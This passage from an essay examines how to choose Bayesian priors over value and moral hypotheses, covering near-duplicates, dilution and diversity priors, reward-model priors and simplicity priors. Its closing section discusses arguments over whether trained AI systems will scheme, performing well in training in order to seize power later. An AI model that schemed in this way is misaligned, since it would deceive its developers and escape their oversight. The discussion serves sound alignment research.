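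As the number of planned observations grows, the prior spreads over more points and approaches the Jeffreys prior. Mattingly and colleagues explain why it almost always consists of separate points. At the optimum, every value with nonzero probability must contribute the same amount of information, and no other value can contribute more. With limited data, the contribution varies smoothly with the parameter, so it reaches its maximum at only a finite number of points.

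This has an odd effect on near-duplicates. Suppose the team will ask only one question, and the two versions of utilitarianism, U₁ and U₂, predict duty-based answers 20% and 21% of the time. The prior with the most expected information gives 1/2 to D, 1/2 to U₁ and nothing to U₂, because U₂ is slightly harder to tell apart from D. If the team plans for unlimited questions instead, U₂ gets 1/3.

Mattingly and colleagues present their method as a way to choose a model that is simple enough for the available data. That makes sense for a single study, where treating U₂ as a copy of U₁ would hardly affect the predictions. It is much riskier for an agent that keeps learning about values, because no later evidence can restore a hypothesis that starts with zero probability. If U₂ disagrees with U₁ about an important case that the question didn't cover, the agent will never take that disagreement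 into account. Abbott and Machta mention a possible compromise, an "adaptive slab-and-spike" prior, which puts extra weight on the simpler models at the edges but leaves some weight everywhere.

### What preference learners use

The tea example is a small version of the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the standard basis for the reward models that developers use to train language models. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score and uses the same logistic formula to convert the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Developers usually fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means they choose the scores that make the observed preferences most probable.

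Maximum likelihood has no finite solution when someone always picks the same option. If they choose tea on ten mornings out of ten, a higher u always fits slightly better. Multiplying the likelihood by a Jeffreys prior on u can penalize high values enough to prevent this, and the product is largest at u = log 21, or about 3.0. The prior is useful here as a correction, whether or not it describes anyone's beliefs. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2023), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, explain that when the number of parameters is fixed, this kind of penalty makes the bias shrink with the square of the number of observations, faster than under maximum likelihood. When the number of parameters grows with the data, they find in a large set of simulations that the estimates need rescaling, and they propose a simple formula for doing so.

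With three or more options, the Jeffreys prior depends on how often the designers plan to compare each pair. Whelan assumes equal numbers for every pair and finds a further problem, that an option the robot never offers can change its predictions about the others. Suppose the designers add juice to a model that contains tea and coffee. After she picks tea over coffee once, the probability that she does so again is about 0.78, rather than 0.75 without juice.

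Whelan wanted a prior for rating sports teams fairly. It should have a finite total and stay the same if two teams swap places, if winning and losing swap places, or if a team is removed from the list. The Jeffreys prior changes when a team is removed. Giving each team's score an independent Gaussian distribution with the same mean and spread meets all four conditions, as does using a similar bell-shaped distribution from the logistic family.

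Someone must choose the spread of these priors, and the choice affects their predictions. If the values of tea and coffee each have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that she picks one drink more than 90% of the time is 0.12. If the standard deviations are 3, the chance is 0.60.

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) repeats Whelan's criteria and uses Gaussian priors in a system that ranks students' work from assessors' comparisons. The system picks each new pair based on earlier answers. A Jeffreys prior would be awkward here because it would depend on the rule for picking pairs, so improving that rule would change the starting credences about the students' work.

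Other recent systems use uniform or symmetric priors. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a reward model that adapts to a few example preferences. It pulls the model's predictions towards a uniform prior over the choice probability, partly to prevent overconfidence. When this prior has full weight, the ideal prediction for a pair is that the preferred answer wins with probability 2/3. With a Jeffreys prior, the same formula would give 3/4. The prior's weight falls as the number of examples increases. At one sixteenth of full weight, the two probabilities are 0.94 and 0.97, so the choice of prior matters most when the model has few examples of what someone likes.

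*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) infers how much a person cares about each of several reward dimensions from choices between pairs of outputs. Its prior is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which gives every dimension the same expected weight, or 1/4 each if there are four. If a designer splits one, such as politeness, into courtesy and tact, the expected weight of the two together is 2/5.

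## Priors that discount near-duplicate hypotheses

A symmetric Dirichlet prior or a reference prior can give a family of hypotheses more weight just because someone split it into near-duplicates. A designer could avoid this by making similar hypotheses share their probability. Statisticians have proposed several ways to do this, but most require someone to decide how similar two hypotheses are.

### Neighbourhoods of models

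Statisticians often have to decide which of p possible predictors belong in a model. There are 2^p combinations, and a uniform prior gives each a probability of 1/2^p. In 1999, the statistician Edward George suggested an alternative, the dilution prior, which spreads probability evenly over neighbourhoods of similar models, then divides each neighbourhood's share among its members. *Dilution Priors* (George, 2010) describes several ways to build one.

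George's example has one distinctive predictor and many interchangeable ones. Suppose a robot is learning which flats someone likes. Its features are quiet and ten almost identical measures of travel time, and each hypothesis is a set of features she might care about. There are 2,048 hypotheses, but they describe only four kinds of person: she cares about neither quiet nor travel time, only quiet, only travel time, or both.

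The uniform prior gives "only quiet" a probability of 1/2,048, while a diluted prior gives it 1/4, the same as each of the other three. If the designers add another measure of travel time, the probability of "only quiet" halves under the uniform prior and stays the same under the diluted one. Under the uniform prior, "both" starts out 1,023 times as probable as "only quiet", so if she cares only about quiet, the robot needs a lot of evidence to reach even odds between the two.

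### Three constructions

The example is easy because the neighbourhoods are obvious. When they aren't, George suggests three ways to find them.

One such prior uses a tessellation, which divides a space into regions. Here, each region contains the possible datasets that one model fits better than any other model with the same number of predictors. A model's prior is the share of randomly generated datasets that fall in its region, so two near-identical models split the share that either would have had alone. This prior is still uniform, but over imaginary data instead of models. It takes a lot of computation because all the models have to be compared.

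A method that needs less computation penalizes models whose predictors are correlated. It multiplies each model's prior by a factor based on the determinant of the correlation matrix. For two predictors with correlation r, the determinant is 1 − r², which is 1 if they are uncorrelated and about 0.02 if r is 0.99. But the penalty applies only to duplicates within a model. If the ten measures of travel time are exact copies, it removes every hypothesis that contains two or more of them. That leaves 22 hypotheses, so "only quiet" gets 1/22, much better than 1/2,048 but still far from 1/4.

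The most general method needs only a distance between each pair of hypotheses. George credits J. M. Steele with the idea of making each hypothesis's prior probability proportional to the sum of its distances from all the others. Three equidistant hypotheses get 1/3 each. If two of them move together until they coincide, the third hypothesis's sum becomes twice each of theirs, so it gets 1/2 and they get 1/4 each. George says this is exactly the kind of dilution we want.

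Unfortunately, the rule gives the right answer here only because two distinct hypotheses are left. Suppose there are three distinct hypotheses, each one unit from the others, and one of them appears on the list m times. Each copy has a total distance of 2, and each of the other two hypotheses has a total distance of m + 1. The copies together get

2m / (2m + 2(m + 1)) = m / (2m + 1)

Ten copies therefore raise the hypothesis's prior probability from 1/3 to 10/21, or about 0.48. The distortion can be worse with more distinct hypotheses. With 100, all equally far apart, enough copies of any one will raise its probability from 1/100 to nearly 1/2.

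The rule also gives higher priors to far-fetched hypotheses. Suppose three moral theories are one unit from each other and a fourth, stranger theory is ten units from each of them. The distances add up to 12 for each of the first three and 30 for the fourth, so the fourth starts with a probability of 0.45, and that probability would be higher if the theory were even further from the others.

### Maximum diversity

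Ecologists have a similar problem when they measure the diversity of a pond with two very similar species of frog and one species of newt. If the three species were equally common, two thirds of the animals would be frogs. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) works out which mixture of species is the most diverse once we take their similarities into account.

Leinster and Meckes give each pair of species a similarity, typically between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). A species' *ordinariness* is its average similarity to an individual picked at random from the pond. Diversity is 1 divided by the average ordinariness. Ecologists disagree about how much rare species should count, so they use different kinds of average, but Leinster and Meckes prove that a single mixture maximizes diversity for all of them. In their pond, that mixture is 47.8% newts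 and 26.1% each of the two frog species.

The same calculation works for the promise case. Suppose the duty-based theory D has nothing in common with utilitarianism, and the two versions of utilitarianism, U₁ and U₂, have a similarity of s. Let d be the probability of D and u the probability of each version. At the maximum, all three theories are equally ordinary, which means that d = u + su. Since d + 2u = 1,

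d = (1 + s) / (3 + s)  and  u = 1 / (3 + s)

D gets a probability of 1/3 if the two versions have nothing in common and 1/2 if they are identical. If both versions value the actions as they did originally, the agent keeps its promise when D's probability is above 4/9, which happens when s is above 0.6.

With this discount, exact copies of a hypothesis add nothing to its total probability, and near-copies add very little. The table shows the total probability of one of three distinct hypotheses when the list contains several copies of it.

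| Copies | Uniform | Sum of distances | Maximum diversity, exact copies | Maximum diversity, copies with similarity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

According to *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), almost every finite set of points with distances between them has exactly one such distribution. So the designers' choice of distances, and of a way to turn them into similarities, usually determines the distribution. Exact clones are an exception, because any division of probability between them is equally diverse.

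The method has a serious drawback for an agent that learns, because it can give a hypothesis a probability of zero. Suppose the team adds a mixed theory on which both duties and welfare matter. If the mixed theory has a similarity of at least one half to both D and utilitarianism, and those two have a similarity of zero to each other, then the most diverse distribution gives 1/2 to D, 1/2 to utilitarianism and nothing to the mixed theory. No later evidence could raise that probability, though many people would consider the mixed theory the most plausible of the three.

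Leinster and Meckes defend this kind of result with the example of a forest. If it has one species of oak and eleven of pine, removing one of the pine species can make it more diverse. They add that anyone who thinks the differences between species are important should choose lower similarities. They also show that no species drops to zero if the similarities come from a family tree. But a tree requires the designers to put the mixed theory on one of the branches. If they put it on utilitarianism's branch, with a similarity of 0.5 to utilitarianism and 0 to D, then D gets 3/7 and the other two get 2/7 each. If they put it on D's branch instead, utilitarianism gets the 3/7.

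*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) starts by requiring that such weights be symmetric, continuous and resistant to clones. It then proposes a general method for constructing suitable weights when the items are points in Euclidean space. Continuity seems especially valuable for priors over values because the weights from a continuous rule, unlike those from a reference prior, would hardly change when two theories start to make slightly different predictions.

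### Which features matter morally

Designers could list features that may or may not matter morally, such as pleasure, autonomy and honesty, instead of comparing whole theories. Giving every subset of the list the same probability amounts to near certainty about how many features matter, even though it seems modest.

*On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* (Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi, 2026) illustrates this with a search for genes related to a disease. If there are a million genes and every subset is equally likely to be the set of related genes, there is a 95% chance that the set contains between 499,000 and 501,000 genes, which hardly any geneticist believes.

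Harold Jeffreys suggested a prior with two levels. It gives the same probability to each *number* of features, from zero to k, and then divides that probability equally among the subsets of that size. For a list of 20 moral features, the two priors compare as follows:

| Claim | Equal weight on subsets | Equal weight on sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty matters | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At most three features matter | 0.001 | 0.19 |
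| All 20 features matter | 0.000001 | 0.05 |
| Honesty matters, given that three other features do | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The last row shows that the two priors also differ in what an agent learns from discovering that pleasure, autonomy and fairness all matter. If it began with equal weight on each subset of values, it learns nothing about honesty, whereas if it began with equal weight on each subset size, it concludes that morality probably has many parts, which makes honesty more likely to be one of them.

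Berger and colleagues report a study of 4,088 genes in which the choice of prior made a large difference. With equal weight on each subset size, one gene had a 0.97 probability of being involved, and 97% of the genes had probabilities below 0.005. With equal weight on each subset, most of the probabilities stayed close to their prior value of 0.5.

However, giving every model size equal weight can overcorrect. In a study of childhood obesity with 47 possible variables, the most probable model contained all 47, even though some of them had a probability of only about 0.2 of belonging in the model. Only one model has that size, so it received the full 1/48 assigned to the size, about 16 trillion times the prior of any particular model with 23 variables. Like My Favourite Theory, choosing the single most probable model favours a hypothesis that doesn't split its prior weight with others. The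 probabilities of the individual variables were much less sensitive to the prior, so an agent that averages over all the models would be safer.

Statisticians disagree about how strongly a prior should favour short lists. Womack, Fuentes and Taylor-Rodriguez (2015), in *Model Space Priors for Objective Sparse Bayesian Regression*, argue that giving every list size equal weight penalizes complexity too little, and derive a prior in which the number of variables follows a Poisson distribution. Under the setting they describe as natural, the expected number of moral features that matter would be about 0.7 for any long list of candidates, with a 50% chance that none matter.

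*Bayesian Multiplicity Correction in the Probabilistic Forward Stepwise Framework* (Womack and Taylor-Rodríguez, 2026) reports simulations in which only priors of this kind could concentrate on the true model when there were many variables. *Effect of Model Space Priors on Statistical Inference with Model Uncertainty* (Porwal and Raftery, 2022) reports simulations based on 14 real datasets, in which priors set on the number of variables did best on average, but some priors that penalized model size more heavily did relatively poorly. These results are compatible because the second paper also judged priors by their estimates and predictions, not only by whether they found the right variables.

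Berger and colleagues couldn't settle on one prior to recommend in general. They suggest that the right choice depends partly on which variables are on the list. If all of them are of real scientific interest, adding more shouldn't make the existing ones less probable, but if many are junk, it should. The same distinction seems right for morality. Adding loyalty to a list of things that might matter morally is no reason to doubt that honesty matters, but if someone adds thousands of features such as hair colour and shoe size, the designers should expect a smaller share of the list to matter.

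These priors depend only on how many features a subset contains, not on whether any of them are duplicates. With three kinds of fairness, giving equal weight to each subset size only lowers the probability that at least one kind matters from 7/8 to 3/4. With ten kinds, the probability falls from 0.999 to 0.91. To keep it at 1/2, the designers have to group the kinds of fairness first. *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) groups predictors into clusters and gives each available cluster the same total probability of supplying the next predictor to enter the model.

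However, grouping can cause individual features to be dropped. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) considers a rule that keeps only variables with a probability above one half. Suppose ten interchangeable kinds of fairness each matter independently with probability 0.067, so the probability that at least one matters is 1/2. If the agent then becomes certain that at least one matters but can't tell which, the probability of each rises to only 0.13, and the rule drops all ten.

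It may also be hard to tell from an agent's predictions whether its prior is good. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes a comparison of a uniform prior, a tessellation prior and a third type on the same data. The priors predicted about equally well but disagreed widely about which variables belonged in the model. That is reassuring for an economist who only wants a forecast, but a robot that will act in new situations needs to know which features someone cares about, because features that occurred together in the old data may not occur together in the new situations.

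Instead of assigning priors, one could use stacking, which chooses the combination of models that predicts best. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) describes stacking as immune to duplication, since adding a copy of a model doesn't make any new predictions available. But stacking needs outcomes to predict. A robot can use people's choices, but moral theories have no comparable outcomes. The weights that stacking produces also aren't credences.

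### Duplicates in preference data

The same idea can protect a reward model from duplicates among the *answers* that people compare. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies the standard method, which fits one score per answer to people's choices between pairs. These scores rank the answers by their average win rate against the others, which depends on what else is on the list.

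Suppose 45% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 15% rank them A, C, B, and the remaining 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C 85% of the time, for an average of 62.5%, so B ranks first by average win rate. If someone adds a copy of B, which beats the original half the time, B's average falls to 58.3%. A's is still 60%, so A now ranks first.

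Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method isn't robust to near-copies and propose a weighted version that is. They represent each answer as a point in a space of possible answers. Much as in George's tessellation, an answer's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer on the list, so near-copies divide a region between them.

In their example, the space is a square, and answers at three of its corners get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth answer close to one of those weighted 0.375 raises the pair's combined weight only to 0.42. But the pair splits that weight very unevenly, with 0.395 for the new answer and 0.025 for the original. The uneven split hardly matters if the two answers mean the same thing, but it would matter for two similar moral theories that disagree about one important case.

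Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small test using descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard method, but left the scores roughly the same under the weighted method. They say the test doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

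The weighted method requires defining the whole space, which brings back the problem of parametrization. Suppose the digital assistant is considering three values for k, the exchange rate between quiet and company: 1/4, 1 and 4. If it measures distance in k, the shares of the range from 1/4 to 4 that lie closest to each value are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40. If it measures distance in log k, they are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25.

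### Where a distance could come from

For reward functions, researchers have already published distances. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose one called EPIC. It removes the effects of shaping from two reward functions, then calculates the correlation ρ between the rewards they give to the same moves:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the rewards are perfectly correlated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Shaping a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the distance. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that distances like this are well suited to identifying equivalent reward functions, because the distance between two functions can be 0 even if they assign different numbers.

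Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimizing one reward function when the other is correct, even in a new environment. EPIC distance is therefore a promising basis for a prior. But it treats a reward function and the same function multiplied by two as one hypothesis, and the two aren't clones for an agent that averages over candidates.

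The designers must also choose a coverage distribution, which determines how much each move counts in the correlation. In the earlier example of the hall, a person may want the kitchen, the left door itself or the storeroom. Suppose the designers calculate EPIC distances for moves out of the hall, convert each distance x into a similarity e^(−x), as Leinster and Meckes suggest, and find the most diverse prior.

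| Share of moves with the two rooms swapped | Distance between kitchen and left door | Kitchen | Left door | Storeroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 shared with left door | 0.50 shared with kitchen | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Half | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

So the prior depends on how often the designers imagine a builder swapping the rooms, and on the units of distance. If they multiply all the distances by ten before converting them, the storeroom's probability in the middle row falls from 0.48 to 0.41.

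Gleave and colleagues recommend that the coverage distribution include a broad range of plausible moves, and report that EPIC gives similar results for a range of distributions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned reward functions on moves unlike their training data, where the rewards they assign are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) compares dozens of distances that differ in how they remove shaping and how they measure what is left, and their scores vary widely. So designers don't yet have a standard distance to adopt.

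Similarity is even harder to judge for moral theories, because people can reasonably disagree about what makes two of them similar. The version of U₂ that counts the damage a broken promise does to trust assigns 0.6 to keeping the promise and 0.2 to breaking it. This version belongs with U₁ if we compare theories by what is fundamentally valuable under each, but with D if we compare them by which acts are right under each in cases like this one. Suppose the similar pair has a similarity of 0.9 and the third theory has a similarity of 0 to both.

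| U₂ is similar to | D | U₁ | U₂ | Keep | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| D | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The agent keeps its promise in the first case and breaks it in the second. Grouping U₂ with D because they recommend the same act reduces the credence in that recommendation, since the two theories now split a single share of the prior.

Choosing a distance therefore reopens the question of individuation, but it is still better than asking whether two theories are the same, because a small mistake about the distance usually leads to only a small mistake in the prior. Gustafsson and Torpman's criterion separates two theories completely because of a tiny chance that they will disagree, whereas a distance based on that chance would treat them as almost one theory. The designers would also have to state their distance openly, which would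 make it easier to criticize than a judgment implied only by how many theories they list.

### Comparing two hypotheses

George points out a drawback of sharing probability among near-duplicates. Suppose the team starts with D and U₁ at 1/2 each, then adds a clone of U₁. A dilution prior keeps D at 1/2 and gives U₁ and its clone 1/4 each, so the odds between D and U₁ change from 1 : 1 to 2 : 1. George thinks the relative strength of two models shouldn't depend on whether someone is also considering a third, and advises against dilution priors for pairwise comparisons.

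No prior can avoid both problems. If D keeps the same probability as U₁, and U₁ has the same probability as its clone, then all three get 1/3 and the utilitarian family's total rises to 2/3. For comparing only two hypotheses, George prefers Bayes factors, which measure how much better one predicts the data than the other and don't depend on the rest of the list. That would suit a seminar debating D against U₁, but an agent deciding whether to keep a promise has to add up its credences across the whole list, so it has more reason to keep the family's total stable than to preserve the odds between two hypotheses.

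## Simplicity priors and arguments from counting goals

A dilution prior requires someone to judge how similar two hypotheses are. A simplicity prior can divide a theory's probability among its versions without that judgment, because it gives less weight to versions with longer descriptions. This formalizes Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations are better, other things being equal.

### Eight versions at three bits each

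Suppose each value hypothesis has a description in binary digits, or bits, and no description is the beginning of another. A hypothesis with an L-bit description gets a weight of 2^(−L), which is the chance of producing that description by tossing a fair coin for each bit. These weights can't add up to more than 1, however many hypotheses there are. Dividing each weight by the total gives the prior.

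In the promise case, suppose the duty-based theory D and utilitarianism each take 10 bits to specify. Each has a weight of 1/1,024 and so a credence of 1/2, and the agent keeps its promise. A philosopher then distinguishes eight versions of utilitarianism. Picking out one of eight takes three extra bits, so each version takes 13 bits and has a weight of 1/8,192. Together the eight versions have a weight of 1/1,024, as utilitarianism did before, so D's credence stays at 1/2. Under a uniform prior over the nine theories, it would fall to 1/9.

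The versions' descriptions can differ in length. If they all start with the 10 bits for utilitarianism, the versions' total weight can't exceed 1/1,024, even if there are infinitely many. Unlike maximum diversity, which gave the mixed theory zero weight, a simplicity prior gives every hypothesis some weight, so later evidence can still raise it.

But the protection depends on the language. If the language has no general word for utilitarianism and gives the pleasure and preference versions unrelated 10-bit names, each gets as much weight as D. The agent's credence in D then falls to 1/3, and it breaks its promise. The same happens if the language has a word for utilitarianism but takes 11 bits to describe duty. The length of a theory's name seems to be no better evidence than the number of place names in Keynes's example.

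### How much the language can matter

Ray Solomonoff applied this idea to computer programs, and Andrei Kolmogorov used it to define complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x in a language A, written K_A(x), is the length of the shortest program in A that outputs x. It depends on A, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For a suitable universal language U, which can run programs from any other language,

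K_U(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c

where c depends on A but not on x.

Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, give a short proof in which they number all programming languages and define a language U. U counts the zeros before the first 1 in its input, then runs everything after that 1 as a program in the language with that number. If A is language number e, putting e zeros and a 1 in front of any program in A turns it into a program in U. So nothing takes more than e + 1 extra bits to describe in U than in A.

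If both languages are universal in this way, the limit applies in both directions. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses Lisp and Python as an example, and says the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. In probabilities, however, the constant is an exponent. As *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) explains, Solomonoff's priors differ by a multiplicative constant, and a translation that takes c bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^c.

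Kolmogorov guessed that complexities measured in different reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which he thought was precise enough to measure the complexity of *War and Peace*. *Combinator Golf* presents a 236-bit program that interprets its own minimalist language, so some of these differences may be at the low end of Kolmogorov's range. A difference of 236 bits can still change a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about 10⁷¹.

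The household robot, by comparison, expects a person to make her preferred drink on 80% of mornings. Each time she makes tea, the odds that she prefers tea are multiplied by four, which is 2 bits of evidence, and each coffee takes 2 bits away. If she does prefer tea, the robot gains 1.2 bits on an average morning. It would need about 200 mornings to overcome a disadvantage of 236 bits, and about 23 years to overcome one of 10,000 bits.

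These are limits, and two ordinary languages may well rank most hypotheses in much the same order, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) points out that, for any two strings, someone can construct a universal machine that reverses which is simpler by giving the more complex string a very short program.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that the choice of language matters only when there is little data, and that an agent can start with a large body of existing knowledge, at the extreme all of science. This is a good answer for predicting what people will do, but it helps less in deciding what is valuable. Science contains a great deal about human behaviour, but D and utilitarianism don't make competing predictions about that behaviour.

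*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that the choice of language needs justification even if different choices lead to agreement in the long run. No computer can calculate the full prior, so a real agent has to use an approximation, and the effect of the choice may then never disappear.

An agent that acts on its prior can have a worse problem, because its actions affect what it observes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior to choose its actions. With one choice of universal machine, an AIXI with a finite lifetime is indifferent between all actions. Another choice makes AIXI follow a policy that the designer picked in advance, as long as the policy's expected rewards don't fall too close to zero. A robot with such a prior might always offer tea and so never learn how much its owner prefers coffee.

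*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. It considers requiring that a natural machine have a short translation into some reference machine, but notes that this only moves the problem to choosing the reference machine.

A designer can even disguise any prior as a simplicity prior. To give D a probability of 3/4, they can write a language with three 2-bit names for D and one for utilitarianism, then add up the weights. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on the goals AI systems might acquire in training, Carlsmith (2023) warns against this kind of "trivial simplicity", in which "simpler" just means "more probable". A real simplicity prior needs a measure of simplicity that someone could defend before seeing the probabilities it produces.

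Using a simplicity prior also requires a reason to expect simple values. For scientific theories, the reason is that patterns in the world tend to be simple. Carlsmith points out that this doesn't apply easily to goals, because there are no "true goals" to discover unless some form of moral realism is true. It could apply to what a particular person wants, since that is a fact about the person. Researchers could check whether simple reward functions usually predict people's choices, though they would first have to decide which choices were mistakes.

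### Separating values from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether a simplicity prior could settle that decision. It represents a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which contains all the person's rationality and biases and turns any reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) is the person's policy. The agent already knows this policy perfectly, so it can't learn anything more by watching the person.

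Any reward function at all can be part of a pair that fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and follows the observed policy. Three pairs are especially easy to construct:

| Planner | Reward function | The person it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Cares about nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action in each state, 0 for others | Wants to do exactly what she does |
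| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action in each state, 0 for others | Always does what she least wants to do |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that these pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. Applying the simplest pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy, and a short program can turn the policy into any of the pairs in the table. Each pair's description is therefore at most slightly longer than that of the simplest pair.

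They also show that a second pair produces the same behaviour as the true pair in every environment. In the second pair, the sign of every reward is reversed, and the planner reverses the signs back before it plans. The two reversals take very few bits, so a simplicity prior can't do much to separate "she likes tea and chooses well" from "she dislikes tea and always picks what she likes least".

Suppose an agent has ruled out everything except the true pair and its mirror image, and plans with the average of their reward functions, weighted by credence. If the true pair is one bit shorter than its mirror image, the credences are 2/3 and 1/3, so the average is R/3 and the agent does what she wants. If the true pair is one bit longer, the average is −R/3 and the agent does the opposite. Changing the language could easily cause this two-bit shift in relative length.

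Among the other pairs, the one with the zero reward function adds nothing to the average, so it doesn't affect what the agent does. The one that rewards doing exactly what she does pushes the agent towards copying her, including her mistakes, much as Lazzati and Metelli's average rewards did.

All this assumes a reasonable language, in which operations like reversing a sign have short descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result fails in some languages, such as one that encodes the true pair as the single digit 0. But a designer would have to know the true pair to write that language.

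They only conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the pairs in the table. They argue that it has to include a lot of detail about people's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The true pair would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, and the same person may change their mind. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates part of the argument in terms of entropy, claiming that a planner and reward function together contain strictly more information than the policy.

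This part of the argument is weaker. A pair that contains more information than a policy need not have a longer description, because the pair may be the shortest way to generate the policy. For example, the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe contain more information than a list of everything that happens, because they also determine what would have happened under different conditions. Yet they may be the shortest description of that list. Similarly, if her values and biases produce her behaviour, describing them could be the shortest way to describe her behaviour.

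The mirror image would remain a problem even then. Designers could exclude it and the pairs in the table by adding a little information about what a sensible planner looks like. But near-copies of the excluded pairs would still fit, and excluding those would take more information. In a talk about the result, Armstrong noted that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be claims like "humans are fully rational". A robot that accepted this claim could wrongly conclude that an owner who forgot to take her medicine did not want to take it.

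People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" that go beyond simplicity, and suggest giving some of these to the agent. Such assumptions may not have to be exactly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

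### Counting the goals of a trained system

A similar dispute concerns the goals that an AI system acquires in training. Developers usually train a neural network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps to improve performance. Several goals could lead to the same good performance. Carlsmith asks how likely a system is to end up *scheming*, which means performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later.

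One argument for expecting scheming relies on counting possible goals. A system that performs well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If the developers reward it for collecting gold coins, for example, it has to want those coins, the reward itself, or something closely tied to them. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because doing well in training would help it get what it wants. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that perform well, so SGD will probably produce a schemer.

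Carlsmith calls this the *strict* counting argument and doesn't fully accept it. It treats SGD as if it picked at random from a list of individual models, but SGD might favor one whole class of models over another. If you don't know whether Bob prefers Mexican, Chinese or Thai food, the number of restaurants of each kind isn't a very good guide to where he ate. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every non-schemer, training could overcome those odds in 100 steps if each step at least halved the remaining possibilities, and 100 steps isn't many in a large training run.

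Carlsmith does find a *hazy* counting argument persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still perform well, so without a good reason to think training avoids them all, the possibility of scheming deserves significant weight. Carlsmith admits that this argument is unprincipled. After taking other considerations into account, Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed systems that are trained with standard methods and sophisticated enough to scheme.

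Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, think both versions misuse the principle of indifference. They illustrate the mistake by making a parallel argument about *overfitting*, in which a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A network that learns the real pattern has to give specific answers to new questions, while one that overfits can give almost any answers, so there are more ways to overfit. By this reasoning, SGD should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

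Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. Of all the functions that get the 992 training problems right, the proportion that also get more than half the others right is too small for standard software to calculate. Yet real networks learn to add. Networks can also learn functions that overfit. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones.

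### What the overfitting example proves

In a comment on the post, Carlsmith agrees that the hazy argument would have given overfitting a high probability in advance, but doesn't think that would have been unreasonable. Suppose Bob's city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing about Bob's tastes, it makes sense to give significant weight to his choosing a Chinese restaurant. If you then find out that he went golfing even though the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, you learn something about his taste in leisure but very little about his taste in food.

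The overfitting result would count against scheming if it revealed a bias in SGD that also disfavours schemers. Carlsmith would like to know what that bias is. It could be a bias towards simplicity, but schemers might have simpler goals than non-schemers.

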